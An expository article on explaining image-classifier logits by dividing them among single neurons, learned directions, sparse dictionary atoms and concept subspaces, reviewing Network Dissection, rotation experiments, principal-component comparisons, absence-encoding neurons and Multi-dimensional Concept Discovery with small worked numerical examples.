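# Subspaces, sparse dictionaries and single neurons as units for explaining image classifiers

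## Background: neurons, directions and subspaces in an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". The network first converts the picture into a long list of numbers, and in many modern designs the last step computes each score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Because a sum splits into terms, researchers can calculate how much of a score comes from each part of the list. Choosing the parts is difficult. A part could be a single number, a fixed pattern across many numbers, or a family of patterns, and researchers have built explanation methods on each of these choices.

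### From image to logit

Most of the methods began with convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. This produces one grid of responses per filter, called a channel, and in the last convolutional layer these grids are coarse. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has 2,048 channels in that layer.

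The values of all channels at one position form a vector. Average pooling takes the mean of each channel over all positions, which gives a single vector for the whole image. Both are *activation vectors*, written φ. A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation vector, so in a convolutional network a neuron is an entire channel.

The *classifier head*, the final linear layer, holds a weight vector w and a bias b for every class. From these it computes the *class logit*, the raw score for the class:

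logit = w·φ + b = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b

The softmax function then turns the logits of all classes into probabilities. Explanations tend to account for a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability of "zebra" also changes when the logit of another class does.

Suppose pooling gives the activations of three neurons, φ = (2, 3, 1), and the head has weights w = (1, −1, 3) and bias 0 for some class. The class logit is 2 − 3 + 3 = 2. Each term is the *contribution* of one neuron, meaning the part of the class logit that an explanation assigns to it. The second neuron is the most active, but it lowers the logit because its weight is negative.

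*Completeness*, which some authors call conservation, means that all contributions, including any remainder, add up to the logit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines it more generally, requiring the contributions to sum to the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. For a linear head and an all-zero baseline, the bias cancels and the difference is w·φ. Authors who work with the last layer usually leave out the bias too.

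### What, how much and where

A *unit* is anything an explanation treats as one part of the representation, most obviously a neuron. People ask three different questions about a unit, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One can ask what the unit responds to, and the usual way to find out is to look at the images that activate it most. One can ask how much it contributes to a particular logit, which depends on the class weights as well as on the activation. And one can ask where in the image it is active. Suppose the image behind the example has just two positions, with activation vectors (4, 1, 0) on the left and (0, 5, 2) on the right. Their mean is (2, 3, 1), as before, and the logit divides like this:

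| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Right | 0 | −2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |

Summing each column gives one neuron's contribution, and summing each row gives one position's contribution. Mapping the row sums is called class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to show which image regions a network uses to identify a class. The map does not show how much each neuron contributed. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) criticizes attribution methods in general for finding the pixels that matter without identifying which visual features the model relies on there.

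A neuron's activity can also differ from its contribution. Neuron 2 is most active on the right, where its contribution is negative. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore draw two maps for every concept, one showing how strongly the concept is present at each position and the other showing how much it adds to the logit there. For a ResNet-50 and ten classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the positive part of the second map had an average correlation of 0.45 with the first. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sanity check, which seems fair, but a correlation of 0.45 still allows the two maps to differ a lot, and the comparison leaves out all negative contributions.

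### Four definitions of a concept

Vielhaben and colleagues order the candidate units by how much freedom they allow. The strictest definition treats every neuron as a concept. A looser one accepts any set of perpendicular directions, where a direction is a fixed mixture of neurons. For example, the direction (1, 1, 0) combines the first two neurons in equal parts. Principal component analysis produces such a set by finding the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

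The third definition no longer requires concept directions to be perpendicular. The argument is that nothing in training forces them to be, and related concepts, such as the parts of one animal, may well have similar directions. The fourth allows a *concept subspace*, a set of directions spanning one or more dimensions and treated as one concept. Each definition includes the stricter ones as special cases.

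The recipe for contributions is the same throughout. Write φ as a sum of parts, one inside each unit, then multiply each part by w. Here is one choice of units for each definition, applied to the running example:

| Definition | Units | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | the three coordinate axes | 2, −3, 3 |
| Perpendicular directions | (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0, −1, 3 |
| Any directions | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | 0, 2, 0 |
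| Subspaces | the plane of neurons 1 and 2; the axis of neuron 3 | −1, 3 |

The weights 1 and −1 cancel along the direction (1, 1, 0), so it gets zero both times it appears, even though φ has a large component along it. If the weights cancelled for every class, the direction would belong to the *null space* of the head, which is the set of directions in activation space that change no class logit.

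When units are perpendicular, the part of φ inside each one is its orthogonal projection onto that unit. Otherwise the split needs an *oblique projection*, a projection onto one subspace along another, and a unit's contribution then depends on the other units. If we keep the plane of neurons 1 and 2 from the last row but replace the axis of neuron 3 with the slanted direction (1, 0, 1), φ splits into (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with contributions −2 and 4. Replacing the axis has changed the plane's contribution from −1 to −2.

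The chosen subspaces often do not span the whole activation space. Vielhaben and colleagues find their subspaces by clustering activation vectors. They then add everything perpendicular to all of these subspaces as one extra unit, so that the components still sum exactly to the original activation vector.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that the fourth definition gives the most faithful concepts because it can capture any linear structure in the layer, and a linear head can use no other kind. They are right about the head when the layer is the last one, but being able to capture any linear structure shows only that the definition excludes none of it. The whole activation space is also a subspace, and as a single concept it receives the entire logit and explains nothing about it. They acknowledge this degenerate case and look at the size and distinctness of their subspaces as well as their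 number.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a *distributed representation*, one concept involves many neurons and one neuron takes part in many concepts. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, cite evidence that image networks learn distributed representations, which is the reason to look past single neurons when explaining them.

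That can happen in at least two ways, which call for different units. Suppose a layer stores one concept along (1, 1, 0) and another along (1, −1, 0). Neurons 1 and 2 both respond to both concepts, but the two directions are perpendicular, so a 45-degree rotation separates them with no loss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that neurons can respond to several features without crowding. The second definition would be enough for such a layer.

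*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1 image out of 100, this happens in 1 image out of 10,000.

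Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small networks trained on synthetic data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features were common, but represented all five, as a pentagon, when they were rare. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a real trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation or other causes. The term is also ambiguous, because some papers, including *Local vs distributed representations*, use "superposition" to mean the mixed responses themselves.

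If a layer holds more features than neurons, no basis can list them all, because a basis has only as many directions as there are neurons. A *sparse dictionary* can have more. It is a learned set of directions, called atoms, a few of which are combined to approximate each activation vector. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations in this way. Its first half turns φ into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and its second half adds up the atoms weighted by these coefficients.

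The rebuilt vector is only approximate, and even a small error can have a large effect on the logit. If the only active atom in the running example is (1, 1, 0), the best coefficient is 2.5, which gives (2.5, 2.5, 0) and accounts for 89 percent of the squared length of φ. But this vector contributes 0 to the logit, so all 2 points come from the error, (−0.5, 0.5, 1).

### Every basis adds up

All four rows of the table of definitions sum to 2, and no cleverness went into that. Take any three directions v₁, v₂, v₃ that together span the space. There is exactly one way to write φ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃, and therefore

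w·φ = a₁(w·v₁) + a₂(w·v₂) + a₃(w·v₃)

The argument requires only that the directions span the space. They can come from the digits of π: (3, 1, 4), (1, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 5). The coefficients are then about 0.26, −0.48 and 0.86, and the contributions are 3.58, −10.99 and 9.41, which add up to the score of 2. Someone who saw only these contributions might conclude that strong evidence for the class narrowly outweighs strong evidence against it, but the large numbers result from the choice of directions. Contributions from a random basis in 2,048 dimensions, or from subspaces made by grouping its directions, also add up to the score, so completeness alone is not enough to identify the right units.

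Elhage and colleagues similarly point out that, in a whole network, multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by its inverse gives an identical model with different coordinates. But they note that convolutional networks apply an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each neuron separately. This makes the neuron axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. The case for neurons therefore rests on how the network produces φ, since the head's weighted sum gives no reason to prefer them.

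One way to test *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses, is to remove units and measure the change in the output. *Local vs distributed representations* measures a unit's importance by setting its activation to zero, running the rest of the network and recording the drop in the logit. At the last layer, however, the rest of the network is a weighted sum, so the drop equals the unit's contribution in every basis. For example, deleting the (3, 1, 4) part of φ lowers the logit by 3.58, which matches its contribution in the explanation. A deletion test can distinguish good units from arbitrary ones only if it acts on an earlier layer or the image itself, or if it compares how well a few units, fixed in advance, account for many images.

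In layers before the head, completeness has a different problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich models, a method can do no better than random guessing at how the output responds to a change in an input feature if its contributions are complete and it treats a sum of one-feature functions term by term. The theorem does not cover the head, because linear models are exempt. The head's contributions exactly predict the effects of deletions, but infinitely many other sets of contributions do too.

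Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, which helps to show how little follows from an exact sum. The lowest level is that the activations carry some information about the feature. The fourth is that replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Any full basis meets the fourth level automatically, even one built from the digits of π, because adding all the parts back together returns φ. A basis built from the digits of π would not meet the third level, which requires the directions to be the ones the network used to store its features.

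## Explaining a logit neuron by neuron

At the last layer, neuron k contributes wₖφₖ to a class logit, so dividing the logit among neurons takes one multiplication per neuron. For a ResNet-50 this gives 2,048 contributions, and a contribution of 0.4 from neuron 1187 means little to someone who doesn't know what that neuron responds to. Finding out requires images, preferably labelled ones.

### Labelling neurons with Network Dissection

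Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling for convolutional networks. They first merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several: a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one neuron is then:

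1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's value at every position. Choose the threshold T that only 0.5 percent of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge each coarse grid of values to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the enlarged grid reaches T. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask, M.
3. Compare the mask with the labelled region L of each concept by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both M and L divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts run over all images that have labels of the concept's category.
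4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, and count the neuron as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels over the whole collection, lamps cover 2,000 pixels, and 200 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 200/2,800, or about 0.07, which is above the 0.04 cut-off, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector even though four fifths of its mask lies outside lamps. The cut-off is lenient when the mask and the labelled region are equally large, because an overlap of 8 percent is then enough. For large concepts it can be too strict. If a mask covers 0.5 percent of the scored pixels and a concept covers more than an eighth of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.04, even if the whole mask falls inside the concept.

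Bau and colleagues report that using a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the tested networks. This makes the method more trustworthy for comparing layers than for naming any one neuron. They score a layer by counting its *unique detectors*, the different concepts its neurons detect, so two lamp neurons count once.

They also had people check the labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. Raters saw 15 images with a neuron's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. People had found valid descriptions for 194 of the 256 neurons in conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer. For those neurons, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.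 *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, adds that the raters did not know which labels came from people.

Some of the gap comes from the vocabulary, since a neuron that detects something missing from Broden cannot get the right label. The activation threshold matters too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that a very high threshold gives only a partial view of a neuron, and that a layer may look uninterpretable at its highest activations but interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

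### The rotation experiment

Perhaps so many neurons get sensible labels because almost any direction in activation space would get one, or perhaps because training lines concepts up with the neuron axes. Bau and colleagues treated the first explanation as the default, because earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between single high-level neurons and random combinations of them.

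Network Dissection multiplied every activation vector from the 256 channels of conv5, in an AlexNet trained on Places205, by a random rotation matrix Q. Each new coordinate is a mixture of all 256 neurons. The paper then labelled the new coordinates the same way it had labelled the neurons. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if all directions were equally interpretable. When the axes were rotated only part of the way towards Q, the number fell gradually with the size of the rotation.

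The rotation does not reduce the network's classification accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. Interpretability by this measure therefore depends on the axes and cannot be inferred from accuracy. The result fits the argument of Elhage and colleagues that applying an activation function to each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special.

This finding is harder to reconcile with earlier work on random combinations, which, according to *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), found that the image patches that most activate random directions also look coherent. Both findings may be right, because a few top patches can resemble one another even if the direction's mask matches no labelled region across a whole dataset.

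The experiment supports the claim that neurons in this layer match Broden's concepts much better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that they match better than learned directions. Suppose the network stored "lamp" as an equal mixture of two neurons. The lamp direction would lie 45 degrees from each. A random direction in 256 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it, and even the closest of 256 rotated axes would typically be about 80 degrees away. The two neurons would therefore match "lamp" much better than the rotated axes, even though a learned direction could match it better still. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several neurons, but they did not include learned directions in this test.

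### One channel or several

Fong and Vedaldi made that comparison, also on Broden. They expected combinations to do better because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene.

They kept the 0.5 percent threshold, so each channel is either on or off at each position. For each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels, they learned one weight per channel. To predict whether a pixel belongs to the concept, they added up the weights of the channels that are on and passed the sum through a sigmoid function. Using the best single channel is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. They fitted the weights and chose the best single channel on training images, then compared the two methods on validation images. This matters because a combination has hundreds of weights and can overfit more easily than a single channel.

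A second task was to decide whether a concept occurs anywhere in an image. For this they weighted each channel's average activation instead of its on/off state. The learned weights therefore define a direction in activation space, and the calculation is a weighted sum like the one in the classifier head.

Combinations did better than single channels on average in both tasks, by up to a factor of four for some colours. To see how many channels it takes to encode a concept, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and refitted them. In AlexNet's conv5, predicting which pixels belong to a concept worked best with 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, using more than 8 channels made the predictions worse. Recognizing whether a concept occurs in the image took about 15 channels for scenes and up to 50 for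 most other categories. The number of neurons that encode a concept thus depends on the task as well as the concept.

A learned combination shows only that the activations carry information about a concept, the lowest of the six levels by which Shi and colleagues grade claims about features. It does not show that later layers add up the same 16 channels with the same weights. Still, together with the rotation experiment, the results suggest that in AlexNet random directions do worst, single neurons do better and learned combinations do best.

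*Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) also finds such combinations, but without labels. The method starts from one image and looks for others that turn nearly the same neurons on and off. It then selects the neurons whose states best separate this group from the remaining images, so a neuron can be part of the pattern by being off. Between 9 and 15 neurons work well in the penultimate convolutional block of the tested networks. One of the resulting groups consists of images of a person with a stick.

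### Neurons against principal components

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared neurons with another set of perpendicular directions, the principal components of AlexNet's activations. They define completeness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. Both sets of directions are complete at the last layer in the sense that their contributions add up to the logit, but they differ in how much a small selection from each set captures.

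The first measure is the share of the variance in the activations that a selection explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components explain 80 percent of the variance. Reaching the same share with neurons takes the 2,782 that vary most. Principal components by definition explain at least as much variance as any equal number of other perpendicular directions, so reaching a given share always takes at least as many neurons as components. But if the neurons varied independently, the principal components would be the neurons and the two numbers would be equal. The ratio of 66 to 1 means that many neurons rise and fall together.

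For the second measure, they removed directions one at a time, starting with those of highest variance, and recorded the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, accuracy fell further when they removed components than when they removed the same number of neurons. This result was not guaranteed in advance, but the comparison is still uneven because removing 42 components takes away far more of the activity than removing 42 neurons.

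Dey and colleagues also ran a study with 22 participants. For each component or neuron, participants saw two rows of images, one ordered along its direction from one end to the other and one shuffled, and had to pick the row with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. The task tested whether people can see an order in the images, which they might do by noticing a change in brightness without being able to name any concept. Other researchers have since run larger human experiments on neurons and dictionary atoms.

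All of these measurements come from AlexNet, although the project's website also shows components for two ResNets and a vision transformer. Principal components have another drawback as units for explaining a logit, because activations can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect the class. In the example from the background section, (1, 1, 0) could be the first principal component and still contribute nothing. Principal relevant component analysis, from *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), extends the standard method to account for the model's response.

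### How a short list can miss most of a logit

Zhou, Bau and colleagues use their labelled neurons as explanatory factors for individual predictions. Nobody reads 2,048 factors, so an explanation of this kind has to stop after the largest few. If S is the set of neurons on the list, then

w·φ = (sum of wₖφₖ over the neurons in S) + R

where R is everything the list leaves out. Without R the explanation is no longer complete, and R can be large even when every neuron outside the list has a small contribution.

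In the three-neuron example, the contributions are 2, −3 and 3, which sum to a logit of 2. A list of the two largest by absolute value would contain −3 and 3. These cancel, so the whole logit comes from the neuron left off the list. A list of only the largest positive contribution would give 3, which is more than the logit.

In a wide layer, the omitted part can consist of many tiny terms. If a logit is 10 in a layer of 2,048 neurons and the top ten contribute 0.4 each, they account for 4 points. The other 2,038 neurons supply the remaining 6, or about 0.003 each on average, which is less than a hundredth of what each of the top ten contributes. The 6 points could also be the balance of 26 points for the class and 20 against it, but the explanation would show this only if it gave the positive and negative parts of R separately. The variance figures from AlexNet do not measure how often this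 happens, because they concern activations in an intermediate layer and not shares of a logit.

Ranking neurons by their contribution to a logit understates concepts most when they are spread over many neurons. If one concept adds 3.2 points evenly through 16 neurons, each contributes 0.2. A concept that adds only 0.5 points through a single neuron will rank above all 16. The explanation will then mention the minor concept and may omit the major one. Each neuron's contribution is correct, but the ranking doesn't add together the contributions of the neurons that jointly carry the larger concept.

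### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

Even with R included, an explanation can mislead if the labels describe only part of what drives a neuron. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that encode the absence of a concept, which it defines as neurons whose activation falls when the concept is added to an image.

A neuron can respond to the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and if something else, either another concept or the bias, activates it when the concept is missing. For example, let s measure how strongly an image shows features of a Border Collie and l how strongly it shows features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. A neuron that computes ReLU(s − l) has the value 2 when s = 2 and l = 0. If Leonberger features also appear, with l = 2, the value drops to 0.

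The images that activate this neuron most show Border Collies and no Leonbergers. Anyone who labels the neuron from these images will write "Border Collie" and miss that Leonbergers inhibit it, because selecting for high activation excludes the inhibiting concept. Weak activations after ReLU do not help much either. A photograph of a Leonberger and a photograph of an empty road can both give exactly 0, although the neuron's input is strongly negative for the Leonberger and neutral for the road.

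To find out whether trained classifiers contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activate each neuron in the last layer of the network's backbone, the part before the classifier head. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The networks were VGG19 and ResNet-50, both convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. These are the average activations:

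| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, pasting in the patches that activate a neuron least removed most of its activation, while pasting in random patches removed about a tenth. Random patches also have unfamiliar edges, so the edges cannot explain the larger drop. The evidence from the transformer is weaker because the changes are small and even the most activating patches lowered the average activation slightly.

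The experiment shows that some image content suppresses these neurons, but a person still has to look at the patches to identify the concept that content represents. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues repeatedly found channels that respond to one class and are suppressed by patches from a closely related one. One of their three illustrated cases involves the Border Collie and the Leonberger. Ruling out a similar breed would be a sensible way to tell dogs apart, though this part of the evidence is qualitative.

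*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single labels to logical formulas, which can include terms such as NOT water. A NOT term records that a neuron's mask and a labelled region do not overlap in the dataset, which is also the case for a concept that has no effect on the neuron. Hesse and colleagues pasted patches showing the negated concepts into images. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51, against 2.53 with random patches for the same neurons. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15.

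Hesse and colleagues propose two additions to the usual tools. First, they look for the images that give a neuron's lowest value before the activation function, as well as those that give the highest. Second, they compute attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the inhibiting concepts are present and receive negative scores.

Contributions to a logit have the same blind spot. In the three-neuron example, the class weight of neuron 2 is −1, so the logit encodes the absence of whatever activates neuron 2. In an image that lacks it, φ₂ is 0 and the logit is 5 instead of 2, but the contributions are 2, 0 and 3, so none of the difference is attributed to neuron 2. These contributions measure activations from a baseline of zero. If the baseline were instead the neuron's average activation, and that average were 3, the contribution of neuron 2 would be −1 × (0 − 3) = 3. Whether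 an absent concept appears in an explanation of a logit therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the unit.

A correction can leave a bias in place if it overlooks how a model uses the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which a colourful patch appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. A standard correction penalizes the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. When the patches appeared beside malignant lesions instead, the corrected model recognized only 17 percent of those lesions, because it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalizing the model for that as well raised the figure to 43 percent. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 percent, matching a model trained on unbiased data.

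For simplicity, Hesse and colleagues assume that concepts line up with neurons, but their definition also works for any direction v if v·φ replaces the neuron's value. Learned directions have the same problem, since someone who labels a direction only from the images that activate it most can miss an inhibiting concept.

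## Dividing a class logit among subspaces of the last layer

When one concept raises a class logit through sixteen neurons, a ranking of single neurons splits the concept's contribution across sixteen entries. Treating the concept as a subspace gives it a single contribution, but requires finding the subspace first. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, clusters activation vectors from the last layer to get candidate subspaces, then divides the logit among them.

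The clustering method was published a year before the division of the logit. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, argued that a single direction is not enough to represent a concept whose appearance varies. Their main example is ImageNet's basketball class, where players wear shirts of many colours. Principal component analysis of VGG16's activations split the shirts across separate components, and no component picked out the ball. Subspace clustering grouped the shirts together and gave the ball its own concept. For golden retrievers, which look more alike, the principal components did better, although two of them covered the nose. These comparisons were judged by looking at example images.

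### Finding the subspaces

MCD has five steps before it touches a logit:

1. Choose a set of images, for instance training images of one class, and collect activation vectors from random positions in the last convolutional layer.
2. Write each vector as a combination of as few of the other vectors as possible.
3. Group the vectors that appear in one another's combinations.
4. Run principal component analysis on each group. The leading components span that group's concept subspace.
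5. Add one more unit, the *orthogonal complement*, which contains everything perpendicular to all the concept subspaces.

The second step, called sparse self-representation, works because a vector in a low-dimensional subspace can be written as a combination of a few others from the same subspace. Suppose the collection is (1, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 4, 4). The first three lie in the plane of neurons 1 and 2, and any two of them can be combined to give the third. For example, (1, 2, 0) is 3 × (1, 1, 0) − (2, 1, 0). The vector (0, 4, 4) is 4 × (0, 1, 1). These combinations therefore sort the collection into a plane and a line. K-means clustering, which groups vectors by distance, could easily group these vectors incorrectly, because (0, 1, 1) is 1.7 away from (1, 2, 0) but 4.2 away from (0, 4, 4).

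Real activation vectors only roughly follow subspaces, so MCD uses a variant of the technique that tolerates noise. It discards vectors that need unusually large coefficients, above the 75th percentile, and refits the rest. Spectral clustering then forms the groups, treating two vectors as similar if either has a large coefficient in the other's combination. The user can fix the number of groups or let the algorithm determine it. A separate heuristic estimates how many components each group needs, so concepts can differ in dimension.

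The clusters seem to capture something that recurs across classes. Vielhaben and colleagues (2022) extracted four concepts from each of four vehicle classes and four more from all the vehicles pooled, then measured the angles between the 20 subspaces. Wheel subspaces from different classes lay close together and far from the background subspaces. A wheel subspace found on one class also highlighted the wheels on vehicles of another.

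None of the five steps uses the class weights w, so the subspaces describe how the collected activations are arranged, whether or not the head uses that arrangement. By contrast, the relevant-subspace methods for earlier layers choose their directions using attributions as well as activations.

### Splitting the activation vector

The columns of the matrix B are the basis vectors of all the concepts, followed by a basis of the complement. The coefficients of φ in this basis are B⁻¹φ. Concept l's part of the activation vector, φˡ, is the sum of that concept's columns, each multiplied by its coefficient. The concept's contribution is w·φˡ, as for any other unit.

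In the running example, φ = (2, 3, 1), w = (1, −1, 3) and the logit is 2. If C₁ is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and C₂ is the line along (0, 1, 1), then together they span all three dimensions and the complement is empty. Only vectors in C₂ can have a nonzero third coordinate, so the part of φ in C₂ must be (0, 1, 1), which leaves (2, 2, 0) for C₁. The dot products of these parts with w give contributions of 0 for C₁ and 2 for C₂.

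If φ is projected orthogonally onto each concept separately, the contributions may not add up to the logit. Here, the projection onto C₁ is (2, 3, 0), which contributes −1, and the projection onto C₂ is (0, 2, 2), which contributes 4. The total is 3, one more than the logit. The two projections sum to (2, 5, 2) instead of φ because both include part of neuron 2's activation. The oblique split avoids this by assigning each part of φ to exactly one unit.

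The drawback, as in the background section, is that a concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are in the list. If the axis of neuron 3, (0, 0, 1), replaces C₂, the contribution of C₁ changes from 0 to −1. So rerunning the clustering with six groups instead of five can change the contribution of a concept that appears in both lists.

Concepts with similar directions make this worse. The lines along (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) are about 6 degrees apart. The activation vector (0, 1, 0) equals −10 times the first vector plus 10 times the second, and their contributions are −10 and 9, for a total of −1. A reader of that explanation would see two strong, opposed concepts in an activation vector of length 1.

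The split also has to be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concept subspaces share a direction, and report that this held in all their experiments. Strictly, uniqueness requires the stronger condition that no direction in one concept's subspace can be built from the other subspaces taken together. For example, the lines along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have no direction in common, but the vector (1, 1, 0) can be assigned entirely to the third line or split between the first two. With class weights of (1, −1, 0), the three concepts could therefore receive either 1, −1 and 0 or 0, 0 and 0. Subspaces fitted to noisy data will usually meet the stronger condition as long as their dimensions add up to less than the size of the layer.

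Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe MCD as an encoder that splits φ into parts and a decoder that adds them. They prove that contributions recover the logit for any encoder and decoder if the decoder rebuilds φ exactly and the steps from the parts to the logit are linear apart from a constant. The completeness of MCD and that of the random bases in the background section are special cases of this result.

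### Where a concept is and what it adds there

The same split can be made at every position of the layer before pooling, and it produces MCD's two maps. The *concept activation map* plots the length of φˡ at each position, and the *concept relevance map* plots w·φˡ. MCD interpolates both to the size of the image.

The image behind the running example has the activation vectors (4, 1, 0) on the left and (0, 5, 2) on the right. With the plane C₁ and the slanted line C₂, the maps are as follows, with each contribution halved because pooling averages two positions:

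| | C₁: activation | C₁: contribution | C₂: activation | C₂: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Total | | 0 | | 2 |

C₁ is strongly active on both sides, but it raises the logit on the left and lowers it on the right. Its total contribution is 0, which would suggest that the concept is irrelevant. The effect can change sign like this only because C₁ has more than one dimension. Along a single direction, the contribution is a fixed multiple of the coefficient, so it can change sign only if the coefficient does. A two-dimensional concept can raise the logit in one form and lower it in another. For the same reason, we can't tell from a subspace's name, such as "wheels", whether a particular wheel raised or lowered the logit.

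SSCCD instead drew its maps by measuring the angle between the activation vector at a position and each subspace separately, with a small angle meaning that the concept was present. The vector on the right is 22 degrees from C₁ and 23 degrees from C₂, so it would count as nearly equally close to both. To score each concept's relevance, Vielhaben and colleagues (2022) turned the maps into masks and applied a separate attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients, to the masked regions. The concepts' scores don't have to add up to the logit, a problem that MCD's split fixed.

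A person interprets a concept by looking at its *prototypes*, the test images that have the highest activation for that concept at any one location. Images that suppress the concept never appear among its prototypes, a weakness that Hesse and colleagues also found in labelling neurons.

### How much of the class weights the concepts cover

Some number has to tell the user when there are enough concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues split the weight vector of the class into a part inside the span of all the concepts and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it. Their completeness score is

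η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

so η is 1 if the concepts cover the whole weight vector and 0 if they miss it entirely.

The score η is the fraction of the squared length of w that lies in the concepts, and it is easily mistaken for a share of the logit. In the running example |w|² is 11. If the plane C₁ is the only concept, it contains the part (1, −1, 0) of w, with squared length 2, so η is 2/11, or 0.18. If the line C₂ is the only concept, it contains (0, 1, 1), which also has squared length 2, so η is the same. But C₁ alone contributes −1 to a logit of 2, and C₂ alone contributes 4. Even at η = 0.5, the part of w in the complement, w⊥, is 71 percent as long as w. The complement contributes φ⊥·w⊥ to the logit, where φ⊥ is the part of φ in the complement, and this can be large, small or negative for a given image.

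The score also does not depend on which activations occur. If the example had a fourth neuron with weight 5 whose activation was zero in every image of the class, C₁ and C₂ would still account for the entire logit in all of these images, but η would fall from 1 to 11/36, or 0.31. Kůr and colleagues draw the same contrast between a geometric score based on weights and the errors they measure over real inputs.

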